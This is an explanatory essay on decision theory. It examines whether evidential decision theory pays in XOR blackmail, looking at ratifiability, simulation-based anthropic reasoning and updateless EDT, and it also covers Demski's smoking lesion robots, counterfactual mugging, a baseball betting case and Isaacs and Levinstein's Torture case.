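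Critics of the wager have replied that XOR blackmail shows EDT to be wrong, so it deserves no credence and there is no reason to hedge. To refuse to pay on these grounds, an agent must be very confident that EDT is wrong. Suppose she measures each theory's stakes in dollars and weights them by her credence in the theory. For a perfect predictor's termite letter, paying is better by $999,000 according to EDT, and refusing is better by $1,000 according to CDT. If her credence in EDT is *q* and the rest goes to CDT, she pays when 999,000*q* > 1,000(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 0.1%. If a thousand recipients were certain to choose alike and she cared about them all equally, a credence of about one in a million would be enough.

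The same arithmetic suggests a better use of the example, as a reason to distrust this way of hedging. Someone 99.8% sure that the payment is wasted would still have to make it, and a critic can object to that without claiming to know that EDT is false. The effect disappears with the 2015 sums, where the stakes are $50 million according to EDT and $100 million according to CDT, so the agent pays only if her credence in EDT is above two-thirds. Evidentialists could answer both uses of the example more directly if they could show that EDT does not recommend paying.

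## Whether evidential decision theory can refuse to pay

### Checking a decision before acting on it

One way to make EDT refuse is to have the agent look again at an act after deciding on it. Richard Jeffrey added such a test to EDT in 1983. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent takes into account that it has decided on that act. Writing D(a) for the decision to do *a*, the act *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*,

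Σₛ P(s | a, D(a)) · u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | b, D(a)) · u(b, s)

The right-hand side makes sense only if an agent can decide on one act and perform another. For example, the trading agent might decide to send the $100 million, but its bank might block the transfer. The evidence this would give about the scandal depends on whether the researcher forecast the decision or the act.

Suppose the researcher forecasts the decision and knows nothing about slips. An agent that holds the message and has decided to pay can infer that there is no scandal. If its transfer were then blocked, it would save $100 million, so paying is not ratifiable. An agent that has decided to refuse can infer that there is a scandal. Paying by accident would add to its losses, so refusing is ratifiable.

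Now suppose the researcher forecasts the act itself, including any slip between decision and act. A blocked transfer would then mean that the researcher had predicted nonpayment, and therefore that there is a scandal. Whatever the agent has decided, it expects to lose less if the money goes through, so only paying is ratifiable. The table gives the losses, in millions of dollars, for an agent that has received the message.

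| Decision | Decision forecast: agent pays | Decision forecast: agent refuses | Act forecast: agent pays | Act forecast: agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To pay | 100 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| To refuse | 250 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) concludes that ratification does not enable EDT to refuse to pay. That is correct for Casper's version, in which the blackmailer's statement is about whether the agent will actually send the money. Soares and Fallenstein's wording also favours this reading, because their researcher perfectly predicts whether the agent will pay. But a researcher who had only the agent's source code could predict its decision much more reliably than whether its bank would carry out the payment.

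Between these extremes, the test can rule out both acts. Suppose the researcher always knows the decision, foresees half of all slips, and never forecasts a slip that does not happen. An agent that has decided to pay then reasons that, if it slipped and refused, the probability of a scandal would still be only 0.4%, so refusing would cost it $0.6 million on average instead of $100 million. An agent that has decided to refuse reasons that, if it slipped and paid, the probability would again be 0.4%, so it would lose $100.6 million on average instead of $150 million. Each decision makes the other act look better, so neither act is ratifiable. By Bayes's theorem, paying is ratifiable only if the researcher foresees at least 99.8% of slips, and refusing only if the researcher foresees no more than about 0.8%. Isaacs and Levinstein distrust ratifiability requirements because they sometimes forbid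 every available act.

Jeffrey's procedure can also cost an evidentialist the million in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it can drive her probability of taking one box to zero, so that she takes both. This happens when the predictor forecasts decisions, which is also the case in which the procedure makes the trading agent refuse to pay. If the predictor forecasts acts, one-boxing is ratifiable, but so is paying. With the same kind of perfect predictor in both problems, the procedure never recommends both one-boxing and refusing to pay.

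### An agent that may be a simulation

Another way for evidential decision theory to refuse to pay depends on how the researcher makes the forecast. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) considers predictors who simulate the agent. A simulation is useful only if the copy cannot tell that it is simulated, since otherwise it might behave differently. An agent that reads the message must therefore consider that it may be the copy and that no real message has been sent.

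Suppose the researcher simulates one copy of the agent, whether or not there is a scandal, and shows the copy the message. The copy decides exactly as the agent would, and it cares about the agent's real money.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Copy and agent read the message; agent loses $100 million | Only the copy reads it; agent loses $150 million |
| Refuser | Only the copy reads it; agent loses nothing | Copy and agent read it; agent loses $150 million |

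The agent now needs a rule for drawing conclusions from the fact that it is reading the message. One well-known rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who have the agent's evidence. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are then:

Pay: (0.996 × 2 × 100 + 0.004 × 1 × 150) / (0.996 × 2 + 0.004 × 1) ≈ 100.1

Refuse: (0.996 × 1 × 0 + 0.004 × 2 × 150) / (0.996 × 1 + 0.004 × 2) ≈ 1.2

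EDT refuses to pay. Refusing is still slightly bad news, because it raises the probability of a scandal from 0.2% to 0.8%, but that difference is worth less than $1 million to the agent. Without the simulation, refusing would raise the probability from 0% to 100%.

The same reasoning does not lead EDT to refuse in the termite letter, where the agent is asked to pay $1,000 and stands to lose $1,000,000. With one simulation and a 0.4% prior, paying loses about $3,000 on average and refusing about $8,000, so EDT still pays. The predictor would have to run eight simulations before the evidence became weak enough for EDT to refuse.

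The result is cleaner under a different rule for counting observers, which excludes only the worlds where nobody has the agent's evidence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 essay, describes this rule among several others. The copy reads the message in all four cells of the table, so under this rule the agent learns nothing from reading it. EDT then gives the losses the agent would have calculated in advance, $100.2 million for paying and $0.6 million for refusing, so it refuses to pay. It also refuses the termite letter. This fits Treutlein's remark that uncertainty about being simulated makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless". But philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and an evidentialist cannot pick one just because it gives a welcome answer about blackmail.

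The probability that the agent is a simulation also depends on how the predictor runs the simulations. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the argument to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. If the predictor simulates her once with the million in place and once without it, two of the standard rules give a probability of 2/3 that she is a simulation. If the predictor runs the second simulation only when the first gives an inconsistent result, the two rules give different probabilities. The argument also seems to need an agent who realises that she will make the same choice in the simulation and in reality.

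None of this helps if the researcher predicts the agent's choice without simulating it. Soares and Fallenstein give the researcher the agent's source code but do not say that the researcher runs it. The researcher could read the code, see that it follows EDT, and predict the payment by working through the argument for paying. In that case no simulated copy reads the message, so the agent knows that it is the real one, and EDT again compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million.

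### Deciding from before the message

Updateless EDT refuses to pay even without any copies of the agent. The agent evaluates policies using the beliefs it had before the message came, then follows the best one. If its policy is no evidence about the scandal, the probability of a scandal is 0.4% whether its policy is to pay or to refuse, and refusing is better by an expected $99.6 million.

The proviso is needed because this is still an evidential theory. Suppose that programmers who build refusers also tend to invest in badly run companies. Being a refuser would then be evidence of a scandal even before any message arrived, and updateless EDT would count this against the policy. With the 2015 figures, paying would become the better policy only if more than two-thirds of refusers faced a scandal. With the termite letter, paying would be better even if refusers had termites only about a tenth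 of a percentage point more often than payers.

Abram Demski had long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for preferring CDT to EDT. But he also thought that agents should choose policies from an earlier standpoint whichever theory they use, and updateless EDT, which does this, refuses to pay. He concluded in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) that, on this view, the case gives no reason to prefer CDT. An evidentialist who rejects updatelessness cannot use this defence, because it applies to updateless EDT and not to the theory Soares and Fallenstein criticised.

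Demski found a case that updateless EDT gets wrong. A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. One type values smoking at +10 and the other at −1, and both value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. The robots use their preferences to calculate what to do, but they cannot inspect those preferences and do not know which type they are. All robots occasionally smoke at random. If smoke-lovers smoked much more often than the others, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the list, so EDT would recommend against it. A smoke-lover becomes indifferent when smoke-lovers smoke only 1.5 times as often as the others, because smoking then raises the probability that it is on the list from 50% to 60%, enough to cancel the +10 from smoking. Smoke-lovers following EDT therefore give up nearly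 all of a harmless pleasure, whereas CDT recommends that they smoke.

Reasoning from an earlier standpoint doesn't help the robots, because they have never known less about themselves than they do now. Demski admitted that this is a bad way to design an agent, and he wondered whether the lesson would hold for other kinds of self-ignorance. In his introduction to *CDT=EDT?*, a later series of essays, he wrote that he had come to reject all the arguments he had thought favoured CDT.

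A harder question for updateless EDT is which earlier standpoint the agent should adopt. Casper describes counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $1. On heads, it gives the agent $10 if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. After tails, paying only loses $1, but an updateless agent who judges from before the toss still pays.

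If the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent may already have known that digit when it first heard of the offer. In that case, it never occupied the standpoint from which paying looks good. It would have to imagine not knowing the digit while knowing everything else that the decision requires, and it is unclear how to choose what to forget. Demski allows that it may be impossible to construct a suitably ignorant standpoint for mathematical facts. In evidential blackmail, the choice of standpoint hardly matters, because refusing is the better policy for any prior probability of scandal below 1. The difficulty is in adopting a general theory of choice to get this one answer.

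*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the move for a different reason. According to the essay, an agent that can commit to a policy in advance should commit to the one that looks best at that time. But an agent that had no such chance has no reason to decide as if it were still in the earlier position, since the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist. On this view, the trading agent should bind itself to refuse if it hears of the scheme in time, and should pay if it first hears of the scheme from the message.

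### Who ends up richer

The one-boxers' argument from wealth supports paying the researcher if the comparison covers only agents who receive the message, because payers in that group lose less than refusers. Among all agents in the original position, however, payers lose far more than refusers, so the argument does not support paying.

The evidentialist can consistently compare only agents who receive the message, because her principle is to compare agents who have the same evidence when they choose. In Newcomb's problem every player has the same evidence, so the comparison covers all of them and favours one-boxing. In evidential blackmail it covers only the agents who have read the message, and favours paying. This assumes that recipients form a fair group for comparison, even though an agent's own policy partly determines when it joins the group.

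Comparing all agents removes that bias, but it assumes that an agent should give weight to situations it knows it is not in. Someone holding the message knows she is not one of the fortunate refusers who never heard from the researcher. Casper accepts the assumption and judges a decision theory solely by whether an agent who wants to maximise utility would commit to the theory beforehand. Evidentialists can reject that standard, but they have little reason to complain that it was designed to make their theory look bad, since it also supports one-boxing, which their theory recommends.

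The same pattern occurs in a bet on baseball. Schwarz cites this example, from a 2008 paper by Frank Arntzenius, as a case where followers of EDT do worse on average than followers of CDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, an oracle truthfully tells her whether she is going to win. If she is going to win, betting on the Red Sox gains her $2 instead of $1, and if she is going to lose, it costs her $1 instead of $2. A follower of EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while betting on the Yankees would gain her 70 cents. Among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox do better, but they are told much more often that they are going to lose.

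Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this bet settles much. They find it odd that anyone could predict whether a bet will win, and note that the argument concerns only long-run tendencies. They wanted a case in which the evidentialist has no favourable comparison left.

### Torture

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports David Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news, but that their case "Torture" supports it more strongly. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will release their prisoner, John, unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. First they show him a coloured light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the lamp to be red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds,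 and he is certain that he will choose the same way each time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

John's credence that he will be tortured is 0.9 if he does not pay and about 0.867 if he does. We can check these figures by counting red lights. A prisoner who never pays sees an average of 1.8 red lights after tails and 0.2 after heads, so the credence is 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9. Rigging the lamp turns a green second light red whenever the first was red. This adds an average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 red lights after either heads or tails, so the credence becomes 1.89 / (1.89 + 0.29) ≈ 0.867. Under EDT, John should pay even if he has to do so twice, as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

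The payment does not affect the coin. It only produces extra red lights that carry no information, which makes each red light less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who gets a day's warning of each attack from a biotech company. It would be silly for her to pay the company to issue false warnings as well, just to make each warning less bad news. EDT would not recommend buying the false warnings, since her risk of migraine is the same either way. But once a warning has arrived, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them. Similarly, John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

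The calculation assumes that "I see red now" is evidence about the coin. Some philosophers hold that John learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view, his credence in torture would be about 0.84 whether he pays or not, and under EDT he should keep his dollar. To avoid this dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes one round's light bright and the other's dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and the major theories of such reasoning all give 0.9 and 0.867.

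The torture case lacks the features that let defenders of EDT dispute the blackmail case. It replaces the uncanny predictor with John's knowledge that he would do the same thing in the same situation. The tickle defence fails because what matters is John's actual choice in each round, and no prior feeling can substitute for it. Comparing outcomes also counts against EDT here. In the blackmail case, payers who get the message lose less than refusers who get it. But among prisoners who see at least one red light, about 84% of both payers and refusers face torture, and the payers also lose money. Payers do better only if one counts tortures per red light instead of per prisoner.

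Two of the ways EDT might avoid paying still apply. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but say they are criticizing the classic theory. Updateless EDT would not pay, because before any light appears, the probability of torture is 0.5 whether the policy is to pay or to refuse.

Isaacs and Levinstein contrast Torture with "Optional Newcomb", where an agent who follows EDT also pays to affect what she learns. Before she chooses between one box and two, the experimenters will show her what is in the opaque box unless she gives them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever is inside. The predictor will have foreseen this and probably left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box, which is then probably full. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, not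 looking is worth about $979,000 to her. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this case less damaging to EDT because paying the dollar stops her from later making a choice that she already regards as worse. John has no such choice to prevent, so he pays only to avoid bad news.

Arif Ahmed points out that calling a decision theory ostrich-like can mean several things. In some senses every standard theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. He would reserve the term for theories that recommend tampering directly with one's own beliefs, which EDT does not. John doesn't tamper with his beliefs, since he knows exactly what rigging the lamp does and draws the correct conclusion from each light. Isaacs and Levinstein don't argue about the word, but they object that John pays to change his evidence without changing his prospects.
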